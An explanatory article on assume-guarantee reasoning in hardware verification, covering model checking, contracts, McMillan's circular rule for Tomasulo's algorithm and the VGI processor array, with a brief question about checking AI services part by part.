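# Assume-guarantee reasoning: checking chips part by part, and whether AI services can be checked the same way

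## How a large chip design is checked in parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a system works correctly by proving something about each part separately and then combining the results by a rule of logic. The proof about one part usually relies on an assumption about its neighbours. For instance, a circuit that stores incoming data may work only if the circuit that feeds it waits for an acknowledgement before sending more, so a separate proof has to show that the feeding circuit does wait. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 1980s for programs that run side by side. Chip designers especially need it because a program that tries to examine every situation a whole chip can get into will run out of time or memory long before it finishes.

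Engineers describe a chip in code at the register-transfer level (RTL). The code defines the value each memory element will hold after the next clock tick, as a function of the current values and the outside inputs. *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) uses the example of a counter that runs from 0 to 7 and then starts again. It has three bits of memory, v0, v1 and v2. At each tick, v0 flips, v1 flips if v0 was 1, and v2 flips if v0 and v1 were both 1. These three rules define the whole counter, while a real chip has many thousands of rules. Designers group them into blocks, each with its own inputs and outputs, and one designer or team usually writes each block.

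### Model checking and state explosion

The standard automatic way to check a block is model checking. A model checker takes a finite model of the design and a property, and explores every state the design can reach. It either confirms that the property always holds or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that violates it. Clarke and Emerson proposed the method in the early 1980s, and Queille and Sifakis independently developed essentially the same one. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) suggest that one reason it caught on first in hardware is that a tool can easily turn RTL into an exact finite-state model, whereas software needs much more interpretation first.

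Properties come in two main kinds. A safety property states that something bad never happens. ("Safety" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with danger to people.) When two processes share a resource, the part of a process's work that uses the resource is called its critical section, and "the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time" is a safety property. If it fails, a finite run shows the failure, because at some step both processes are in their critical sections. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "a process that asks to enter its critical section eventually enters it". No finite run can refute this, since the process might still enter at the next step. A counterexample has to go on forever, which in a finite design means a run that ends in a loop where the process keeps waiting.

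Exploring every state is difficult because there can be so many. The counter above has eight states, but a circuit with n bits of memory can have up to 2ⁿ, so each added bit can double the work. Combining blocks multiplies their state counts, so two blocks with 1,000 states each can have up to a million joint states, and ten such blocks can have up to 10³⁰. This growth is called state explosion. Qadeer (1999), in *Algorithms and Methodology for Scalable Model Checking*, put the practical limit of exhaustive exploration at designs with about 50 to 100 Boolean state variables (bits of memory), roughly the number in two or three 32-bit registers.

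Qadeer's figure of 50 to 100 bits was a fairer guide to what an engineer could count on than the records of the time, which came from favourable designs. From the late 1980s, checkers stored whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of a logical formula, instead of listing states one by one. Clarke and colleagues report that the first such checkers handled examples with more than 10²⁰ states and later ones more than 10¹²⁰, or roughly 400 bits. But the compression works only where the reachable states form a regular pattern. For the middle output bit of a multiplier, the diagram grows exponentially with the width of the numbers, whatever the order of the variables.

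Later solvers could handle much larger designs. One advance was bounded model checking, which describes k clock cycles of the design in a single formula that can be made true exactly when the design can go wrong within those cycles. A SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values that make the formula true. Clarke and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory elements), a hundred times Qadeer's limit, in which this method found a bug 37 steps deep in 69 seconds. The two sizes aren't directly comparable, though, because finding no bug within k cycles proves nothing about cycle k+1 unless k is known to be large enough to cover every reachable state, and the k required is hard to compute.

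The algorithm that now does most of the proving in hardware is IC3, also called property-directed reachability. It searches for an inductive invariant, a condition Inv that meets three requirements:

- Init ⇒ Inv: it holds in every initial state.
- Inv ∧ T ⇒ Inv′: if it holds now, it holds after one step. T is the relation between a state and its successor, and the prime marks the next state.
- Inv ⇒ P: it implies the property P.

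Any such condition proves P for runs of every length, so nobody has to enumerate the states or write out long runs. If IC3 finishes in time, it returns evidence that someone else can check. *IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this evidence as either a trace that a simulator can replay or an invariant that a separate program can verify. The paper relies on these outside checks to let a language model rewrite parts of the checker's code. A rewrite is kept only if all the answers it produces pass them.

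In *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that their IC3-based checker solved 606 of 840 benchmark problems with a limit of one hour each, against 533 for the next best engine. They still name state explosion as a significant challenge. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that the best checker at the October 2025 competition solved 274 of 330 bit-level safety problems within an hour on sixteen cores. Of the 594 bit-level problems, which include liveness problems, 86 were not solved by any entrant. The organisers had removed the problems that all entrants could solve in ten seconds, so the competition's success rates are for the harder cases.

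Much depends on finding the right invariant, and language models have begun to help with this. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small controller that loads a counter, counts down and then raises a signal called finish. Two copies run side by side with partly different inputs, to check that the difference cannot leak through the timing of finish. A conventional engine, working bit by bit, proposes that one state bit of the first copy is 0, which is true after one clock cycle but false later. A language-model agent that reads the RTL proposes that the two copies are always in the same state, which is why the property holds. A solver checks every proposal before the proof uses it, so a bad guess wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong. The system solved 10 of 14 benchmarks, four of which all three comparison checkers had failed to solve.

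Better solvers can check larger blocks whole, but a chip has many such blocks, and the number of possible states still multiplies when they are combined.

### Contracts

The test module in the two-copy example contains an "assume" line and an "assert" line. The assume line restricts the inputs so that either the shared input a is zero or both copies receive the same value of b. The assert line states the property to be checked, that both finish signals agree. The checker covers only runs that satisfy the assume line. In this example, the assumption only defines which differences the comparison allows. When a block sits among other blocks, an assume line is a claim about those neighbours, and someone has to prove it.

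An assumption and a guarantee together make a contract. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, set out the usual definition in terms of sets. A behaviour is a complete history of the values on all the signals. A property is a set of behaviours, namely those that meet some criterion, and a component is also a set of behaviours, namely those it can show. A component M satisfies a property P when M ⊆ P. A contract is a pair (A, G) of properties, and M satisfies the contract when every behaviour of M that meets A also meets G:

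M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component can therefore do anything when its environment breaks the assumption and still satisfy its contract. For example, a divider whose contract assumes that the divisor is never zero may output anything when it receives a zero. If no environment could ever meet the assumption, every component would satisfy the contract. When the assumption holds, the component must meet its guarantee in every possible run, so one bad run among billions breaks the contract, however unlikely that run is.

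### The basic rule

To get from contracts on blocks to a fact about the system one needs a proof rule. The simplest uses a notation that Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, take from Amir Pnueli. The triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ is true if any system that contains M and satisfies A must also satisfy P. Write M₁ ∥ M₂ for two components running together, and "true" for the empty assumption, which rules out nothing. The rule is then:

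```
⟨A⟩     M₁       ⟨P⟩
⟨true⟩  M₂       ⟨A⟩
---------------------
⟨true⟩  M₁ ∥ M₂  ⟨P⟩
```

If M₁ guarantees P assuming A, and M₂ guarantees A unconditionally, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P. Proving the second premise is called discharging the assumption. The rule holds because a history is possible for the pair only if it is possible for each component, so the behaviours of M₁ ∥ M₂ are M₁ ∩ M₂. Since M₂ ⊆ A, we have M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ M₁ ∩ A, and M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P by the first premise.

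Giannakopoulou's *Automating Compositional Verification* applies the rule to a sender and a receiver with four signals. The sender accepts an item from outside (*in*), passes it on (*send*), waits for an acknowledgement (*ack*) and repeats. The receiver waits for *send*, delivers the item outside (*out*), returns *ack* and repeats. The property P is that *in* and *out* alternate, beginning with *in*, so nothing comes out that did not go in, and no second item enters before the previous one has left.

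Checked alone, with no assumption, the sender fails. A model checker has to allow for any neighbour whatever, including one that produces out at the very first step, or one that produces it twice after a single send. The sender therefore needs an assumption A about its neighbour:

- out occurs only after a send, and once for each send;
- ack never occurs between a send and the out that answers it.

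The assumption needs both clauses. If it restricted only out, the sequence in, send, ack, in would still be possible, and two items would have entered with none delivered. Under the full assumption, the sender can only repeat the sequence in, send, out, ack, so in and out alternate. This establishes ⟨A⟩ sender ⟨P⟩. The receiver, checked by itself, can only repeat the cycle send, out, ack, which meets both clauses, so ⟨true⟩ receiver ⟨A⟩ also holds. The rule then shows that the pair satisfies P, without anyone having to build the joint state graph.

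Checking in parts saves no work on an example this small, because the receiver has three states and the assumption, written as a state machine, has two. A receiver that also stored the item in a buffer, checked it for errors and converted its format might have many thousands of states. The assumption would still have two, because the sender's proof depends only on the order of three signals. If an engineer later redesigned the receiver, only the receiver's check would need repeating.

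How much a small stand-in can achieve shows in a processor controller that Berezin and colleagues describe. An access unit fetches instructions and an execution unit interprets them, and one property the designers want is a liveness property: the execution unit keeps receiving instructions for ever. In place of the execution unit, the checker used a reduced process that looks the same from the access unit's side. The access unit together with this stand-in had only 196 reachable states. The reduction was possible because the execution unit handles many different instructions, but its memory accesses fall into a few basic patterns. (Strictly, this is a sister technique, in which a program derives the stand-in from the neighbour itself. In assume-guarantee reasoning a person usually writes it, and may leave out far more.)

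Two blocks often depend on each other, and the proof can then alternate between them. Berezin and colleagues describe a version that first shows that M guarantees one fact without any assumption. It then uses that fact to show that M′ guarantees a second, and uses the second to show that M guarantees the desired property. This isn't circular, because each assumption has already been proved. When every block's guarantee depends on its neighbour's, no such order exists, and the proof needs circular reasoning, justified by induction over time.

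### Refinement, composition and hierarchy

A chip has more than two blocks, and their contracts have to fit together. Suppose a designer needs a memory block that accepts a request every other cycle and answers within ten cycles. A block that accepts a request every cycle and answers within four will also do. Its contract assumes less and guarantees more, so it is said to refine the contract the designer needs. In the notation of Incer and colleagues, a contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. The weaker assumption, A, is the larger set because more environments meet it. The comparison uses each guarantee in its widest form, which counts all behaviours outside the assumption as acceptable.

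Composition is the operation that gives the contract of two blocks joined together. Its guarantee is simply G₁ ∩ G₂. Its assumption is

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

where ¬ stands for everything outside the set. This is easier to read as a conditional: if both blocks keep their guarantees, then both assumptions hold. The outside world has to supply only what the blocks do not already supply to each other. Say block 1 assumes that its input x is at most 10 and guarantees an output y no greater than x + 1, while block 2 takes y as its input and assumes that y is at most 15. The pair as a whole needs only x ≤ 10 from outside. The requirement on y has vanished from the joint contract, because block 1 discharges it.

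This lets separate teams or companies work at the same time. Incer and colleagues describe a firm that wants a system with contract C and finds two contracts, C₁ and C₂, whose composition refines C. The firm builds the first part itself and orders the second from a supplier. If each part satisfies its own contract, the firm knows, before anyone connects the parts, that the assembled system will satisfy C.

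In practice, contracts get longer with each use of the composition formula. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that replaces the exact result with a simpler, slightly looser contract that mentions only the signals still visible from outside. Loosening is harmless here because any system that satisfies the exact contract also satisfies the looser one. The tool does not accept two blocks that drive each other's inputs when both blocks' assumptions depend on those inputs.

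Designs can also be related by refinement. Qadeer calls a detailed design a refinement of a simpler specification when every behaviour of the design is also a behaviour of the specification. To check one block, an engineer surrounds it with the specifications of its neighbours instead of their RTL, and the specifications can be much smaller. Grumberg and Long prove two facts that justify this. First, adding a neighbour to a component can only remove behaviours, so any property that holds of the component in every environment also holds in the full system. They allow only properties about what happens on all runs, not properties that require some run to exist. Second, if M refines M′, then M combined with any third component refines M′ combined with the same component, so a specification can replace its design wherever the design occurs.

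Repeating the substitution gives a hierarchy. At the bottom, teams prove that each block's RTL satisfies the block's contract. One level up, several blocks form a unit, and the proof about the unit uses the blocks' contracts, not their RTL. The unit's own contract then replaces the unit at the next level, and so on up to the chip. Each proof deals with something small, but the argument for the whole chip depends on every proof, and on each team relying on the same contract that the team below proved.

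### Where the rule came from, and what it promises

The idea was applied to programs before it was applied to chips. Proofs about sequential programs, in the style that Floyd and Hoare introduced in the 1960s, attach a condition to the point between two pieces of code. The first piece must establish the condition, and the second may rely on it. In 1981 Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy extended the idea to networks of processes that exchange messages. Around the same time, Cliff Jones developed "rely" and "guarantee" conditions for programs that share memory, where one program can change a variable between any two steps of another. Pnueli, who had earlier brought temporal logic into computer science to describe programs that never stop, expressed the method in that logic in 1984, and the rule above uses his triple. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport later gave a general account of how to combine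 specifications that separate the environment's part from the component's. Incer and colleagues credit them with first stating the principle behind the composition formula.

A rule like this should be sound, meaning that it never lets anyone derive a false conclusion, and ideally complete, meaning that every true conclusion has some proof that uses it. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, by Namjoshi and Trefler, shows that the non-circular rule is both. The proof of completeness is simple. If M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P, one can choose a full description of M₂ as the assumption A, and both premises then hold. But that description is as large as M₂, so checking M₁ against it means exploring the joint states, which the rule is meant to avoid. A suitable assumption therefore always exists, but whether a small one exists depends on the design. The paper also shows that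 several circular rules in use were sound but incomplete, mostly for liveness properties, and gives a circular rule that is complete.

The hard part of the method is finding the assumptions. Qadeer, who had spent months with colleagues on such proofs, wrote that decomposition needs substantial help from human experts and that applying it systematically remains "somewhat of a black art". Sifakis was more pessimistic in the 2009 lecture. He thought the state of the art had fallen short of researchers' early expectations, and that any fully general theory of compositional verification would require too much computation to be practical. He advised looking for results about particular classes of systems and properties, and most of the successes on real chips fit that advice.

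Engineers may soon want to check AI systems part by part too. Eric Drexler has described general AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single all-purpose agent. Such a collection would resemble a chip in having many parts, connected through interfaces, with far too many joint states for anyone to examine. However, a block of RTL comes with an exact model of everything it can do, so someone can prove a guarantee over all its behaviours and neighbouring blocks can safely rely on that guarantee. The behaviour of a neural network or a language-model agent comes from training on data. What does a contract need from a component, and which of those things can a trained component not provide?

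## Tomasulo's algorithm: parts that each assume the others are correct

The basic rule must start from a block whose guarantee holds whatever its neighbours do. A processor that executes instructions out of order may have no such block. Each part produces correct values only if it receives correct values from other parts, which depend on it in turn. In 1998, Ken McMillan proved a design of this kind correct in *Verification of an Implementation of Tomasulo's Algorithm by Compositional Model Checking*, using a rule that lets each part assume the others are correct. He worked at Cadence Berkeley Labs, a research laboratory of a chip-design software company, and had written SMV, the model checker that carried out the proof.

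### The circuit

Some instructions could run sooner than their place in the program suggests. Take these three, in which r1 to r7 are registers, the processor's small stores for single values:

```
1.  r1 := r2 + r3
2.  r4 := r1 + r5
3.  r1 := r6 + r7
```

Instruction 2 has to wait for the result of instruction 1. Instruction 3 uses neither result, so a processor with spare capacity could start it immediately. But the outcome must be the same as if the instructions had run in order. Instruction 2 must use the value of r1 that instruction 1 produced, and r1 must end up holding r6 + r7. Robert Tomasulo published a method for running instructions out of order while preserving the outcome in 1967, and modern processors use it or related techniques.

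An arriving instruction goes into a reservation station, a slot that holds it until both its operands (the values it works on) are available. Each register holds either a value or a tag, which is the number of the station whose instruction will produce the value. In the example:

- Instruction 1 enters station 1, and r1 receives the tag 1.
- Instruction 2 enters station 2, which copies the value in r5 and the tag in r1. Register r4 receives the tag 2.
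- Instruction 3 enters station 3, and the tag in r1 changes from 1 to 3.

Once a station has both values, it can send its instruction to an execution pipeline, which does the arithmetic. The result, labelled with the station's tag, comes back on the result bus, a set of wires that reaches every station and register. The value replaces that tag in every station or register that holds it. So when r2 + r3 comes back with the tag 1, station 2 takes the value and can start. Register r1 now holds the tag 3, so it does not take the value, which instruction 3 would have overwritten anyway. Station 1 becomes free for another instruction. If an instruction arrives when no station is free for it, the unit raises a stall signal and the instruction waits.

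The specification is a much simpler machine that executes each instruction completely as it arrives, in order, and may stall at any tick. The circuit is correct if it refines this machine. Checking this directly is infeasible. With 16 registers, 16 stations and 32-bit data, the values alone take 16 × 32 + 16 × 2 × 32 = 1,536 bits of memory, and Qadeer put the practical limit at 50 to 100 bits.

Checking each part by itself fails for a different reason. A station takes operands from the bus, and those operands may be wrong if nothing restricts the bus. The execution pipeline adds whatever operands it receives, so the bus carries correct results only if the stations sent correct operands. The registers store values from the bus and pass them to the stations. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani describe the same obstacle in *You Assume, We Guarantee*. They verified another Tomasulo circuit in the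 same year with their own tool, Mocha, and found that a part usually meets its specification only when something constrains its surroundings.

### The circular rule

Proving that the stations are correct if the bus is, and that the bus is correct if the stations are, does not by itself prove that both are correct. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, shows this with two tiny programs. One waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1. The other waits until x = 1 and then sets y to 1. Both variables start at 0. If either variable eventually becomes 1, so does the other. But when the programs run together, each waits for the other forever and neither variable changes.

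McMillan's rule attaches times to the assumptions. Let p₁ and p₂ be safety properties, one for each of two parts, and let "p up to t" mean that p holds at every clock tick from 0 to t. The rule is:

```
p₁ up to t−1   implies   p₂ up to t
p₂ up to t     implies   p₁ up to t
------------------------------------
p₁ and p₂ hold at every tick
```

The model checker can prove each premise from the RTL of one part. The conclusion follows by induction over time, with each step relying only on facts that earlier steps have established. For t = 0, "p₁ up to −1" is true because it covers no ticks. Therefore p₂ holds up to 0, so p₁ holds up to 0, so p₂ holds up to 1, so p₁ holds up to 1, and so on.

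*Getting started with SMV* (McMillan, 1999), a tutorial for the tool, gives a two-bit example. The bits x and y both start at 1 and swap values at every tick, and the properties to prove are that each is always 1. To check x, SMV replaces y with the constant 1, which it assumes only up to the previous tick. It then checks y in the same way, so each check involves one bit of memory instead of two. If both bits started at 0, x would still be 1 whenever y was 1 one tick earlier, but both bits would stay at 0 for ever. The check at tick 0, the base case, would catch this.

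In the rule as written, the proof of p₁ at tick t may use p₂ at the same tick, while the proof of p₂ may use p₁ only up to the tick before. Hardware proofs need both kinds of assumption. A memory element takes its new value one tick after its inputs change, but a logic gate has no delay in this model, so proving something about its output at tick t requires an assumption about its inputs at tick t. Same-tick assumptions in both directions would be unsound. If wires x and y are each a copy of the other, assuming that y is 1 proves that x is 1, and assuming that x is 1 proves that y is 1, but both wires could be 0.

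When there are many properties, McMillan therefore puts them in an order. The proof of a property may assume earlier properties at the current tick, but it may assume later properties and the property itself only up to the previous tick. SMV works out most of the order from the wiring. It allows a proof about one signal to make a same-tick assumption about another only if a path of gates leads from the assumed signal to the one being proved. No such path may lead back.

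To see why this is sound, suppose some property fails. At the earliest tick when any property fails, choose a failing property that has no other failing property before it in the order. Everything its proof assumed is true, because nothing failed at an earlier tick and nothing earlier in the order failed at this one. So the property holds, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if there is a first moment of failure, which is why the 1998 rule covers only safety properties.

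Rushby used PVS, a theorem prover that checks every step of a logical argument, to confirm that a two-part version of the rule is sound. The final proof was short, although other groups had apparently worked for months on similar proofs without success. Like several other circular rules, this rule is incomplete. Rushby became interested in it because of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant computer networks that has a similar circular dependency. The computers can keep their clocks synchronised only if they agree on which of them belong to the group, and they can agree on that only if their clocks are synchronised. Time breaks this circle too, because synchronisation in one round depends on membership in the round before.

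With this rule, the engineer also doesn't have to write an inductive invariant of the kind IC3 looks for. For a complicated processor, such an invariant has to describe in detail which combinations of control signals can occur. McMillan's assumptions cover every tick from 0 on, so the model checker can start from the initial states and compute which states the part under test can reach.

### What each part may assume

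To use the rule, McMillan had to define the correct value at each point where data passes from one part to another. The circuit does not contain all these values. A station that holds a tag, for instance, has no record of the value it should receive. But the specification machine executes each instruction as soon as it arrives, so it has the correct values of both operands and the result from the start. McMillan added auxiliary variables, extra memory that exists only for the proof, to store these three values for each station when an instruction enters it. SMV ensures that no part of the real circuit reads the auxiliary variables, so removing them does not change the circuit's behaviour, and the proof's conclusions still hold.

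A refinement map is a statement that relates a signal in the circuit to the specification, either directly or through these recorded values. McMillan wrote four of them, but the table has five entries because the one about operands has two cases with separate proofs.

| Refinement map | What it requires | Other maps its proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Register tag | If a register holds the tag of station j, station j is full and its recorded result is the value that the specification has in that register | None |
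| Waiting operand | If station j is waiting for station k, the recorded result of k is the recorded operand of j | Register tag |
| Operand value | If station j holds a value as an operand, it is the recorded operand | Register value, waiting operand, bus |
| Bus | A value on the result bus with the tag j is the recorded result of station j | Operand value |
| Register value | If a register holds a value, it is the value that the specification has in that register | Bus, waiting operand |

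The proofs about register tags and waiting operands need no circular reasoning, but the other three do. A station's operands are correct if the bus and the registers delivered correct values. The bus delivers correct values if the stations' operands were correct, and the registers hold correct values if the bus delivered correct ones. But an operand that a station holds at tick t came from the bus or a register at an earlier tick, so no part's correctness at a given tick depends on its own correctness at that same tick.

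The waiting-operand map can be proved by assuming the register-tag map. When an instruction enters station j and needs register i, which holds the tag k, the register-tag map implies that the recorded result of station k is the correct value of register i, and therefore the operand that station j should eventually receive. This remains true while station j holds the tag k, since neither station can change until k's result comes back. McMillan did not have to spell out this argument for SMV, only write a single line that named the register-tag map as the assumption and the waiting-operand map as the goal. The model checker explored the cases.

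That line relies on several assumptions about the same signal, which earlier rules did not allow in a circular argument. Station j's operand could have come from any of the 16 registers, and the register-tag map gives a separate statement about station k's result for each register. The proof has to assume all 16 statements at once, together with the definition of the recorded result itself.

### From 8,192 checks to two

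Each check uses the RTL of at most two registers or stations. The others become free variables, which may take any value at any tick except where an assumed map restricts them. Grumberg and Long's result about added neighbours makes this safe. SMV also removes any logic that cannot affect the property under test. This lets it treat each of the 32 data bits separately for most of the maps, but not for the execution pipeline, because each bit of a sum can depend on carries from other bits.

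Small checks are useful only if there are not too many of them. The waiting-operand map covers every pair of stations and every bit, which gives 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 instances to prove. Almost all of them are copies of one another. Swapping the numbers of stations 3 and 7 throughout the circuit would change only the names, not the behaviour, so a proof about stations 3 and 5 is also a proof about stations 7 and 5. Only two cases differ, depending on whether the two station numbers are equal. In each case, checking a single bit covers all 32, so SMV checks 2 instances instead of 8,192.

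The engineer must declare which parts are interchangeable, and SMV checks this by applying simple rules to the code. The code may compare two station numbers for equality or use one to pick an entry from a table, but it may not name a particular station, such as station 0. Real designs break symmetry in places. An adder treats its bits differently, and the logic that chooses a station for a new instruction may favor some stations over others. The engineer marks such lines, and SMV does not apply the shortcut in any proof that uses them. The waiting-operand proof does not use the adder, so it can still treat all bits alike.

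### The result, and a missing connection

SMV verified all the maps and the unit's outputs in 92 seconds on a 266 MHz Pentium II processor. The design had 16 registers, 16 reservation stations, 32-bit data and one four-stage execution pipeline that could only add integers. Werner Damm and Amir Pnueli had already proved a version of the algorithm correct by hand. They used an intermediate model and argued that a concise proof needed one. McMillan's proof connects the specification directly to a circuit described bit by bit.

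The 92 seconds are for a corrected design. In the version that McMillan's paper describes, the verification fails. The tutorial recreates the error and gives the counterexample tick by tick:

1. An instruction that will write to register 0 enters station 0. Its correct result is 0.
2. Station 0 sends the instruction to be executed.
3. The result comes back with the tag 0. At the same tick, a new instruction that needs register 0 enters station 1. The register still holds the tag, so station 1 copies the tag and misses the value that is on the bus at that moment.
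4. Another instruction, with a result other than 0, enters station 0, which is now free.
5. Its result comes back, also with the tag 0, and station 1 takes it.
6. Station 1 now holds the wrong operand.

The fix is a bypass, a connection that sends a value directly from the bus to a newly arrived instruction that needs it. The bypass required one more line in the proof's refinement map. A simulation would find the error only if a test happened to make an instruction arrive at the tick when its operand returned, and then reused the same station.

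When a proof is done in parts, a check can fail either because the map is false or because the proof assumes too little, so counterexamples need careful reading. This one is genuine, but at tick 5 the result comes back before station 0 has sent the instruction for execution, which could not happen in the real circuit. The check allowed this because the bus only had to follow the refinement map, which fixes the value that may appear with a tag but not when it may appear. The corrected design passes under the same loose assumption, because its stations and registers handle results that arrive too early. McMillan concludes that the more robust the parts of a design are, the simpler the refinement maps can be.

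### Limits, and how later proofs removed some of them

McMillan listed several limits in 1998. Dividing the proof into lemmas took substantial human insight, although the text of the proof was much shorter than that of the design. The result held for one fixed size, so adding registers meant running the checks again. The unit could not handle exceptions, the events that force a processor to abandon work it has begun, such as an interrupt, an arithmetic error or a wrongly predicted branch. The specification may also stall at any tick, so a unit that stalled for ever would have satisfied it.

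In 1999 McMillan removed the first limit, on size, in *Verification of Infinite State Systems by Compositional Model Checking*, by proving the algorithm correct for any number of registers and stations, any word size and any arithmetic function. The proof follows one operand from the station i that produced it, through register j, to the station k that uses it. A tag then needs only three possible values: i, k and "some other station". Comparing two tags that both have the value "some other station" gives "unknown", because they may or may not refer to the same station. Any property that holds in this reduced model holds in the full design, however many stations there are. For arithmetic, the specification and the circuit share a lookup table with arbitrary contents, which can represent any function.

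This proof needed only two main lemmas, one for operands and one for results, each of which assumes the other. SMV turned them into 11 checks, the largest with 25 bits of memory, and finished in under four seconds. McMillan took about 70 minutes to write and debug the proof. That time makes the method look faster than it usually would be, because he wrote SMV and the design had already passed an earlier proof. Writing and debugging the design had taken far longer.

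Allowing any number of execution units created a new problem. To keep the check small, the proof follows one unit and ignores the rest, but an ignored unit might send a result with the wrong tag and clear a station too early. McMillan excluded this with a lemma stating that no unit returns a result for a station that is waiting for a different unit. The lemma fails for the same reason when checked for one unit alone, because another unit might interfere first and disrupt the station. With the circular rule, it is enough to prove that each unit is never the first to interfere, because if no unit is ever first, none ever interferes.

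McMillan then changed the design by adding a reorder buffer, which holds results and writes them to the registers in program order. The proof worked for the new design unchanged, because its lemmas refer only to three signals (the operands in the stations, and the value and tag on the bus), and those signals kept their roles. An inductive invariant for the whole machine would have needed revision, because it has to refer to nearly every part that stores anything.

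When a branch depends on a result that is not yet available, the processor predicts which way it will go, continues on that basis, and cancels the work if the prediction was wrong. Jhala and McMillan (2001), in *Microarchitecture Verification by Compositional Model Checking*, extended the method to a design with branch prediction, exceptions and a buffer that can reorder memory accesses. Instructions fetched after a wrong prediction complicate the proof because the specification never executes them and so provides no correct values for them. Jhala and McMillan added an auxiliary bit that marks these instructions as "shadowed", and applied their refinement maps only to the others. They also used two further lemmas, that the processor never cancels an unshadowed instruction and that it never lets a shadowed one write its result to the registers.

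Jhala and McMillan wanted to know whether the proof would grow out of control as they added features. For a simple in-order processor, the proof was 5,700 bytes long. Out-of-order execution brought it to 7,000 bytes, prediction and exceptions to about 13,000, and the memory buffer to about 18,000, slightly less than the description of the processor itself. Sawada and Hunt used a theorem prover to verify a similar processor, and their proof was about 1.9 million bytes long, with nearly a million of those bytes used for an inductive invariant. Their processor also handled external interrupts, which Jhala and McMillan left out, and the length of a proof is only a rough guide to the work behind it, but a hundredfold difference is too large for such details to explain. Both Sawada and Hunt and another team reported that writing invariants was among the most time-consuming parts of their work.

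Another 1999 paper, *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, dealt with the unit that always stalls. In it, McMillan extended the rule to liveness properties and proved that every instruction eventually finishes, provided that the circuit shares its resources fairly.

The proofs still needed human insight. In the 2001 proof, the model checker could handle only two instructions at a time. The natural argument about memory compared two stores with one load, so Jhala and McMillan had to find extra lemmas to avoid handling all three instructions at once. Henzinger and colleagues also had to write by hand the simplified descriptions that stood in for each part's neighbours. They came to think that the gap between the design and its specification was a bigger obstacle than the design's size. Two identical copies of a huge circuit should be easy to compare, but when a specification describes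 only the inputs and outputs, the engineer must supply everything in between.

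## The VGI chip and later accelerators: many processing units, each with a short specification

After their Tomasulo circuit, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani turned to VGI (Video Graphics Image), an image-processing chip that other people were building, from the University of California, Berkeley. It had about six million transistors. Vision Systems Design's *Parallel DSPs exploit MIMD architectures* (1998) gives the planned layout as 16 clusters of six processors, which together would perform four billion operations a second on two watts. Of these 96 processors, 64 were identical compute processors, each with about 30,000 logic gates and 800 bits of memory. Even one compute processor was far too large for a model checker of the time to handle whole.

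A program for VGI spreads its work over several processors. Each one takes data from its input queues, computes, and sends results to queues in other processors. A sender may be faster or slower than its receiver, so the two exchange signals, called a handshake, before each item moves. Each processor has a three-stage pipeline, which must pause when an input queue is empty or when the receiving queue has no room for a result.

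The designers had only an English description and some elaborate timing diagrams, and much of the verification effort went into writing a proper specification. Henzinger, Liu and colleagues (1999) developed it in discussions with the designers and present it in *Formal specification and verification of a dataflow processor array*. The specification gives the programmer's view of the chip. Each processor executes a whole instruction in one step, and data passes through first-in, first-out queues with an arbitrary delay. The specification leaves out the pipeline, the handshake and the clock.

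### Specifications in place of neighbours

Suppose a design has two units with circuits P₁ and P₂ and specifications Q₁ and Q₂. To prove that P₁ ∥ P₂ refines Q₁ ∥ Q₂, the group makes two smaller checks:

- P₁ ∥ Q₂ refines Q₁
- Q₁ ∥ P₂ refines Q₂

Each check includes one unit's real circuit and replaces the neighbouring unit with its specification. The argument is circular, but it is sound for the same reason as the Tomasulo proofs.

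The specification often contains too little detail to stand in for a neighbouring part. Henzinger and colleagues show this with a three-stage pipeline that fetches operands, computes and writes the result to a register. Its specification has a register file (the full set of registers) and an output, but nothing that corresponds to the stages in between. They first tried to prove the output correct using the output circuit alone, but the check failed because nothing restricted the registers that circuit reads. They then added the pipeline's register file, the stage that feeds it, and the stage before that. The check passed only once it included the whole pipeline, so splitting the proof saved nothing.

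They then wrote abstraction modules, short descriptions of signals inside the circuit in terms of the specification. The circuit has forwarding logic, which finds an operand that a later stage has computed but not yet written to its register. The abstraction module for an operand replaces this logic with a one-line rule that the operand equals the value in the specification's register file unless the pipeline is stalled. Another module sets the circuit's register file equal to what the specification's register file held two steps earlier. With these modules, each check needed at most one of the three real circuits they describe (the two operand units and the register file).

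An abstraction module must be detailed enough for the neighbour's proof to succeed but simple enough to keep the check small. The operand module specifies no value during a stall, because no neighbour uses the operand then. Henzinger and colleagues consider this kind of incompleteness essential.

The proof also needs witness modules. The specification's register file is hidden, and the circuit contains no copy of it because the circuit's registers lag two steps behind. Without a witness module, the checker must search for hidden values that make each run of the circuit a legal run of the specification, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of specification states. A witness module computes the hidden values alongside the circuit without affecting it, much as McMillan's auxiliary variables do. The checker then only has to confirm that the specification allows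 each step, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of states.

The simplest witness is a copy of the specification's register file, which requires some extra memory in the check. But adding one kind of module can create a need for the other. The abstraction module that refers to the register file "two steps earlier" introduces a delayed copy, which the circuit also lacks, so it needs its own witness. The group had expected assume-guarantee reasoning and refinement to solve large problems more or less directly, but found that success depended on constructing these modules well.

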